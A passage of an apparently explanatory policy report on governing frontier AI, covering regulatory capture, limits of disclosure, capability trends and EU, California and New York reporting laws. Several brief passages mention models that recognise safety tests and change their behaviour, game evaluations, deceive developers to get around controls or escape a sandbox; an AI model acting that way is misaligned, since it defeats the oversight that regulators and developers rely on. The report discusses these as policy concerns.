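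The economist George Stigler put forward the best-known theory in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain that Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and companies buy with money, jobs and votes. Governments have the power to coerce, and companies want them to use it to provide subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. An industry usually has a lot at stake in a rule, while each voter has too little at stake to keep track of it.

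Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states limited truck weights more strictly where trucks competed with railways over short distances, and took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long rail routes may have had fewer people, which made heavy trucks less dangerous. Within a decade the United States had also started to deregulate airlines and trucking, and had passed environmental laws that industry opposed. Stigler did accept that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018). Sam Peltzman later revised the theory so that officials balance industry's support against that of other groups.

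Peltzman also argued that useful safety rules can protect big companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples of drug approval, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks closed. The same could happen in AI if every developer had to pay for elaborate tests. This objection is weaker against laws such as California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only the most expensive models.

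Stigler described capture by interest, in which officials get something for favouring the industry. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency discovers a fact that would hurt the company, and the company offers a favour, perhaps a well-paid job, if the agency hides the fact from the government. In the worked example, a developer with a high-risk model would offer up to 40 for the regulator's silence. The government could pay officials at least that much for reporting the finding, or reduce the developer's loss from the delay so that it has less reason to offer anything. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) treats an official's chance of joining the regulated company as a financial option, whose value varies with signals such as the official's effect on the company's taxes or reporting rules. Giving an official with these incentives more information doesn't help, because the official already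 knows enough, but publishing the information might, because the official could no longer suppress it.

Officials can be captured through dependence even if they want only facts from the industry. A company that supplies most of the evidence can influence the result by choosing what to include, what to leave out and how much to send. Wagner (2010), a law professor, calls it "information capture" when companies dominate decisions by supplying too much information. Wagner (2011), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, adds that American administrative law does nothing to limit the flow and even encourages participants to overwhelm agencies. If a frontier AI law demanded every test log, a small office that couldn't read them all could become more dependent on the developer's own summary.

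Voluntary access also makes a testing institute dependent on the developer. An institute that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access to the developer's next model. A legal right of access would remove that worry, and more technical staff would help the institute decide what to ask for.

Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, including its view of which risks are serious and which critics are worth hearing, without anyone offering or withholding anything. Critics said that the American offshore drilling regulator had come to identify with oil companies before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. This kind of capture is the hardest to establish, because officials and engineers may agree for good reasons. One sign would be that officials readily accept evidence from developers but resist equally good evidence from outside researchers. Lobbying records mostly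 help detect capture by interest, while interviews with officials are more useful for detecting dependence and a shared outlook.

The remedies can conflict. Hiring engineers from frontier developers makes a government less dependent on the companies' explanations, because a former employee knows which tests are missing from a report. But these engineers may bring their old employer's assumptions and hope to return to the industry. Banning such hiring avoids those problems but may leave government staff unable to question the reports they receive.

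### When officials cannot judge what they receive

Disclosure is only useful if someone in government can make sense of it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed what he calls "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Legislators can delegate work to a central bank, for example, because they can still monitor it, judge its record and take the power back. Rost was writing about a future superintelligent AI that would understand people much better than they understood it.

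Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the idea to six existing arrangements and argues that disclosure stops working as the systems become more capable. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is an easy case. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a trained reviewer could assess the statistical model if a court made it available. Frontier models that recognise safety tests with nearly 80 percent accuracy and change their behaviour are a hard case. An examiner could have all of a model's internal numbers and training logs and still not know what it would do in ordinary use.

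Rost distinguishes information asymmetry, which ends once the better-informed party shares what it knows, from a problem in which an official receives the information but cannot process it. The second problem gets worse as models improve while the official's abilities stay about the same.

Only part of Rost's evidence concerns the abilities of models, however. He also includes developers that write their own safety standards, run their own tests and interpret the results. A legislature could appoint an outside overseer for these developers, which wouldn't require anyone to become more intelligent. Another of his examples is the difficulty of measurement. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but an AI test can only show that a model has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. This is a serious obstacle to requiring proof of safety before release, but regulators approve drugs even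 though trials can't rule out every rare side effect.

Rost's comparison of six arrangements cannot show that the models' capability caused the differences between them. He alone rated the arrangements, on six criteria each, and he says that another analyst might rate some of them differently. Voluntary commitments by frontier developers did worst, with all six criteria strained or failing. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI did best, with only one criterion strained or failing. The sentencing courts had three, although they oversee less complex systems than the agency does. The agency also has legal powers and more than a century of practice, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023. Rost accepts that the institutions' age and design could explain the pattern about as well as the models' capability.

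People who cannot judge an expert's reasoning already have ways to decide whom to trust. Rost discusses some that the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested, such as checking how an expert holds up against rivals, whether other experts agree, and whether the expert has a record of accuracy or a conflict of interest. Rost thinks these methods fail for frontier AI because a model at the frontier has no community of peers, and much of its record comes from tests that it can game.

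That objection applies more strongly to a model than to the company that made it. Several companies train frontier models, so engineers at rival firms can criticise a developer's safety claims, as can academics and government testers. But rivals may all prefer to keep quiet about a danger they share. Models could also check other models, although those trained in similar ways may miss the same problems. Rost's argument would be much stronger if one developer had a model far beyond anything its rivals understood.

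A partly unreliable test can still be useful. In the worked example, if a government test flags 90 percent of high-risk models and wrongly flags 10 percent of low-risk ones, a regulator that delays every flagged model reduces its average loss from 48 to 26.8. If high-risk models evade the test so often that it catches only 30 percent of them, the loss rises to 43.6, still slightly lower than with no test. The regulator should ignore the test only if it catches fewer than about one high-risk model in seven. Gaming therefore reduces the value of disclosure gradually, as long as officials know roughly how often the test fails.

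Officials can also act without understanding how a model works. A drug regulator can recall a medicine because patients are falling ill, even if nobody yet knows why. Rost agrees that regulators can have the power to stop a system without understanding it. He also praises an American procedure that specifies in advance which changes a maker may make to a medical AI device without a new review. Two months after his paper, the US Commerce Department used export controls to compel Anthropic to withdraw a model, which makes his claim that no institution can do this to a frontier developer less persuasive.

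Checking outcomes works best when failures are common, visible and small enough to survive. Regulators could learn fairly quickly whether a model gives bad medical advice by comparing its answers with what happened to patients. But they would have to act before the first catastrophe, so they cannot build a record of how often a model helps cause one. For that risk, they still depend on tests before release and on experts who can explain why a good test result should be believed.

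## Measuring AI progress against government timetables

The claim that governments fall behind within months compares the speed of lawmaking with the speed of AI progress. Lawmaking is easy to time because every stage has a date. AI progress has no agreed unit, so researchers track several measures instead: test scores, the price of reaching a given score, the length of the tasks models can finish, and the pace of research inside a developer.

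### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from 41 benchmark tests into a single index. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The index can keep measuring progress after that because some models have scores on both the old tests and the harder new ones, which lets Epoch work out how the tests compare. Examiners use the same kind of statistics to compare students who took different exams.

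In Epoch AI's method, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model gets half marks when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that level. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, it needs about 35.

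Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a similar change in four measures and found one in the index and some of the other three.

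Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, Epoch's newsletter gave the model a record score of 174. Epoch's trend line for that week was at 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval of about 164 to 174, so the model was at the very top of the expected range. The comparison is slightly unreliable because Epoch had changed its statistical method on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and had fitted the trend to older scores.

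A more basic problem is that a point may not mean the same thing at different places on the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. For some tasks, such as making a scientific breakthrough, any success would be transformative, and a higher success rate would matter much less. If Lewis is right, the index can show that a law will apply to better models than its drafters knew, but not that those models will be "twice as capable" in any useful sense.

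### The price of a given score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

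Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Another study it cites found a fall of 24.5-fold on one set of maths problems but only about 3-fold on another. Thirteen-fold is therefore best read as a rough average.

Prices matter to a regulator because they affect how many people can use a capability. A capability that only a few well-funded groups can afford when a bill is drafted may be affordable to thousands of people by the time the law applies. But the estimate covers only scores that some model has already reached, so it can't show how quickly new capabilities arrive. It also leaves out safeguards, which can keep a cheap model from helping with dangerous work.

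### Task length and the pace inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model and had to guess how long people would need for some of them.

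According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a faster rate of one doubling every four months. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

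*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, varied the assumptions about how long people take. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. That is fairly reassuring for a comparison with legislation, which depends more on the rate of change than on the exact number of hours. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

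METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

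Anthropic had meanwhile told prospective shareholders, in its filing for a public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's findings mean that Anthropic had already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

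### The European calendar

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading language model. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. EU governments added some in late 2022, and the European Parliament wrote stricter ones in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous.

The table lists the main dates alongside the scores in Epoch's September 2026 data, which start in 2023. A "record" is a model that scored higher than every earlier one.

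| Step | Date | Full months since proposal | Best index score by then | New records since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 | No score | – |
| Parliament and governments reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 31 | 126.2 | 1 |
| Governments give final approval | 21 May 2024 | 37 | 128.8 | 3 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | 130.0 | 1 |
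| Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 147.5 | 5 |
| Commission can fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | 63 | 162.5 | 8 |

The total of five years and three months is misleading because most of the measured progress happened after the final vote, during waiting periods that legislators had written into the Act. The best score rose by about 36 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and August 2026, and nearly 34 of those points came after the vote. Negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT appeared, which is quick for the EU, but almost 32 more months passed before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

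Those waiting periods gave companies time to comply and the Commission time to hire staff and work out detailed guidance. But in the last of those years a new record-holder appeared about every six weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, and few customers may still be using those models by then.

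In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, would apply as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products would move from August 2027 to August 2028. At 14 points a year, scores would rise about 19 points during the longer, 16-month postponement, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the cost of a given score would drop about 30-fold over the same period.

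### The American calendar

In April 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted a bill on testing frontier models. Five months later, CBS News described Congress as stalled on AI.

Epoch's trend line rose by about 8 points between mid-April and mid-November. The record score rose faster, gaining about 15 points in roughly seven months, from 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader at the start of April, to 174 for Fable 5.2. Part of that gain may come from Epoch's change of method. At least four models set records in that time, and OpenAI's version numbers went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2.

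The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to final approval. An American bill introduced in April 2026 that took as long would pass in May 2029. If the current trend continued, the best models would have gained about 43 points by then. Congress can act much faster, and nobody knows whether the trend will last. A law could also stay useful through many model releases if it let an agency choose the tests, instead of fixing a threshold as SB 1047 did.

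### How well anyone foresees the next few months

Long timetables would matter less if legislators could predict roughly what models would be able to do when a law took effect. The best-documented test of such predictions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) made forecasts on many subjects, including AI.

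Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In 2025, the institute compared their forecasts with outcomes. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent, so the experts' knowledge seems to have helped somewhat.

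Most of the biosecurity experts in a later survey, which the institute published in 2025, made a similar mistake. They expected that no AI model would match a team of top virologists on a difficult laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. An official who relied on their forecasts would have expected this capability at least five years too late.

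People who follow the models closely have also had to revise their forecasts quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest METR time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra was judging the direction of progress, since METR's confidence interval was too wide to prove the forecast wrong yet.

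The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a bigger revision in November. After publishing the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, it had moved its forecasts later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought them forward again. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Even the forecaster who expected it soonest had previously given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

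METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the assessment implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that much acceleration by November was below 4 percent under their most aggressive model. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that month.

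These revisions are better evidence that forecasting is difficult than of what will happen in 2027. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. Their main source is an estimate for a single company, and most of the evidence behind that estimate is secret. But they are full-time specialists on this question, and their model still did not predict a change less than three months away. A legislature that fixes its rules two years ahead faces a considerably harder forecasting problem.

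No government appears to have published a record of dated, numerical predictions about AI capabilities that outsiders could score, though governments may have better forecasts in classified files. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030 without saying how likely each one was. Scenarios help officials prepare for several futures, but they can't show how well those officials predict. It is therefore impossible to say whether governments forecast AI worse than developers do.

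### Do benchmarks exaggerate the change?

A model can score well on tests and still do a job badly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

Businesses have also adopted AI more slowly than the index has risen. About a quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

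For laws about the use of AI at work, these figures are probably a better guide than the index. An employer can't discriminate with a hiring system it hasn't bought, however capable the latest models are. The EU's proposed postponement mostly concerns rules of this kind, so it would probably do less damage than 19 index points suggest. The damage could still be considerable in industries that adopt AI early, such as computing and publishing, where Fortune reported that more than 60 percent of firms used it.

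Adoption rates are a poor guide to dangers that a few users can cause. A criminal group can attack a hospital with a new model on the day it gets access, even if most hospitals have never used AI. Harm can also start while a developer is using a model internally, and no survey of businesses would detect that. Rules on testing and security, including the kind Trahan and Obernolte drafted, have to keep up with what the best models can do.

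## What companies must disclose and what stays hidden

Rules on testing and security can keep up with the best models only if regulators know what those models can do, and most of that information comes from the developers. They publish some of it by choice. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues describe most such risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it a legal requirement.

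### What developers publish

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured how much AI companies make public. A foundation model is a general model that people use to build other products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its size and test results, and 36 cover its use after release.

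The researchers asked each company to report on its flagship model. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from public information.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big American developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little benefit in a high one.

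The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the researchers changed how they measured it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, all with low scores, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. The 2024 rise was also partly artificial, because companies wrote their own reports for the first time that year and used them to release new information.

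Some of the decline is real, however. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower. Mistral fell 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those the researchers contacted, 74 percent agreed to write a report in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025.

Companies disclose least about their training data, their training computation, how people use their models and the economic effects of that use. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Companies publish many safety test results, but seldom in enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell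 how much of a good score comes from memorization.

*A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) scores companies on a 100-point index, but the total is a crude guide to what a safety regulator needs to know. A company gets the same credit for publishing its water consumption as for publishing its risk tests. The index counts only public information, so a developer could tell UK AISI a great deal and still score badly. It covers released models (Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 in this edition), and none of its indicators directly concerns the unreleased models that developers use in-house.

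### Three disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act all require developers of frontier models to disclose information. The EU rules come with a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
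| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", normally those that took more than 10^25 operations to train | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
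| What they publish | A summary of training content | A transparency report for each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | The same |
| What officials receive | For systemic-risk models, a safety framework, a detailed report on each model and reports of serious incidents | Reports of critical safety incidents; from large developers, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus registration by large developers |
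| Who receives it | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
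| Power to stop a release | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | Only if a large developer has not registered or paid its fee |

Of the EU, California and New York, only the EU has a general power to keep a dangerous model off the market, under Article 93 of the AI Act. Even there, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release. California and New York can punish a developer for hiding a danger, but if the developer reports it honestly, their disclosure laws give officials no way to stop the release.

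Sources give different start dates for the New York law because Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in two stages. She signed the original act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The original act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, gives 1 January 2027, as does a law firm's analysis, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, another law firm's alert about the December signing, gives 1 July 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) described the act as taking effect in November 2026, but the state had only opened registration.

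The amendments replaced the entire substance of the act, so older descriptions of it are also unreliable. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version has lower fines than the original proposal and omits outside audits and whistleblower protections. It keeps the 72-hour deadline. Unlike California's law, it also lets the state office write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York's law may be easier to update.

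The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. If the state has a one-in-ten chance of catching a false report, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $100,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major release. Developers would probably worry more about bad publicity.

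New York's fines for hiding an incident also apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report within 72 hours, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. The attorney general can also seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own safety framework. This makes the frameworks enforceable but gives companies a reason to promise less in them.

Either state law could fall before it has much effect. DWT considers both prime targets for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it sees as too burdensome.

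### Internal deployment

The largest disclosure gap in these laws is for models that developers use only in-house. Kwon and Casper argue in their January 2026 paper that a regulator may be unable even to start investigating such a model.

A company could train a powerful model, use it only to speed up its own research, and tell nobody. An agency would normally establish that the law covers the company before demanding documents, checking compliance and penalising any violation. But whether the law applies depends on facts that only the company knows, such as how much computation went into the model and what staff do with it. The agency can't force the company to disclose these facts until it has shown that the law applies, and it needs the facts to show that.

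Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a 2025 federal bill that would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Officials would have to know which companies to ask. If a developer refused, the bill would bar it from releasing its model, but that would not deter a company that had no plans to release it.

The argument is strongest for a company officials have never heard of. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and officials already know about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. New York's registration rule requires large developers to identify themselves. A legislature could go further and let officials ask any company with enough computing power whether it has trained such a model, with a fine for a false answer. Similarly, Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission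 within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold. It is unclear whether this applies to a model the developer never plans to sell.

Officials can know who the developers are without knowing which models they run internally or how capable those models are. For that information, New York will rely on the same kind of company-written summaries as California, without the underlying test data. New York is also setting up a research centre to examine whether AI systems are safe, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre might eventually help check developers' claims, but the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to let the centre's researchers test internal models.

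The revenue threshold creates another gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, build an AI researcher for its own use and have almost no revenue. It would not count as a large developer in New York, so it would not have to register or send summaries of internal risks. It would owe no transparency report either, because that duty begins when a developer gives a third party access to the model. Its main remaining duty would be to report critical safety incidents, and the state could not fine it for failing to report them. California's thresholds are the same.

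Much of what large developers must disclose depends on words that the state laws leave open. A developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the term. Developers also decide when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company could call each change minor.

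Quarterly summaries limit how long such changes can go unreported, but at the recent pace of releases, one summary could cover two record-setting models. New York also lets a developer propose a different schedule, and DWT advises large developers to consider negotiating for less frequent summaries.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts a system into service. A developer could argue that this covers a model used only by its own researchers, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this would work. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use, so the exemption should end once staff rely on the system for real work. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think it should not cover a system that speeds up the development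 of commercial models.

The Act applies "putting into service" to AI systems, but its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, an explanatory passage that treats a model as being on the market if its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Their reading is reasonable, but recitals are not binding, and the boundaries were still untested when they wrote. It also covers only systems that a developer puts into service in the EU, so a model that staff use only in San Francisco may fall outside the Act.

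Even for internal models the Act covers, Kwon and Casper expect the EU AI Office to receive little more than the developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The code requires a detailed report, with test results, only when a developer places a model on the market. But if an internal model can count as being on the market, as their use of Recital 97 implies, the developer should arguably have to submit the detailed report for it too.

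### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees can tell officials things that a company's management would leave out. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to send monthly updates on any investigation. But Kwon and Casper point out that the law's protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found evidence that a model was dangerous might not be protected.

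New York's act has no such protections. It lets any member of the public report an incident, so an employee could do so and hope that general employment law offers some protection against dismissal. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of its rules.

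Incident reports are less independent than whistleblowers, because the developer usually writes them. They can still reveal what management would rather keep quiet, since hiding an incident is illegal and someone inside may expose it later. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer concludes that an incident has happened, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. A developer that monitors its internal models poorly may never learn enough to start that period.

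The state definition of a critical safety incident is also surprisingly narrow. New York's version covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, if it results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident
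- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

If foreign spies copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft. It apparently wouldn't have to report a model that escaped its sandbox through an ordinary software flaw either, if the model didn't deceive or injure anyone. A regulator would want to study these near misses before a disaster. The EU code is better here because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the developer never releases the model.

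Even a good incident-reporting rule informs officials only about failures. Kwon and Casper note that officials would still know little about how a developer's internal systems normally operate, which makes it hard to recognise when something is starting to go wrong.

### How much secrecy is justified

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, or of an attack that got past its safeguards, could help someone repeat it. Details of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Developers also want to avoid helping competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of METR's assessment.

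The New York act lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years.

Concerns about security and misuse don't fully explain what companies withhold. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models, which leaves them little control over misuse, yet they scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index. Fear of lawsuits may partly explain why companies are reluctant to discuss training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues mention, and a detailed list of sources could invite more lawsuits. Companies understandably want to avoid being sued, but that is a poor reason for a regulator to go without the information.

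Most of the legitimate reasons for secrecy concern competitors, criminals and hostile governments. A confidential report to a regulator would reach none of them unless it leaked. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom-of-information law and requires the office that receives reports on internal use to restrict access to them. Leaks are a serious concern because an office that held every developer's most alarming findings would be an attractive target for spies. But that risk is mainly a reason to have good security and collect only what officials will use, and it doesn't justify telling them nothing.

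In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that tracks how 13 organisations document the effects of their models, raises a different objection to confidential reporting. It worries that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which it argues cannot on its own create the trust and accountability that public information does. Outside researchers have found many weaknesses that developers missed, but they can't look for errors in a report they never see, or tell whether officials have ignored a warning. Charnock and colleagues favour a compromise in which the public gets summaries and government gets the details. This would probably meet more of the objection if developers also had to publish a note of what the summaries leave out.

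Confidential reports may not reach other parts of government either. The act allows New York's office to share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other agencies but does not require it to. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. The office's first annual report to legislators is due in January 2028 and will include only anonymised, combined information about incidents. Legislators may therefore not learn of an incident in early 2027 until a year later, and the report will not name the company involved.

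## Government staff, budgets and access to models

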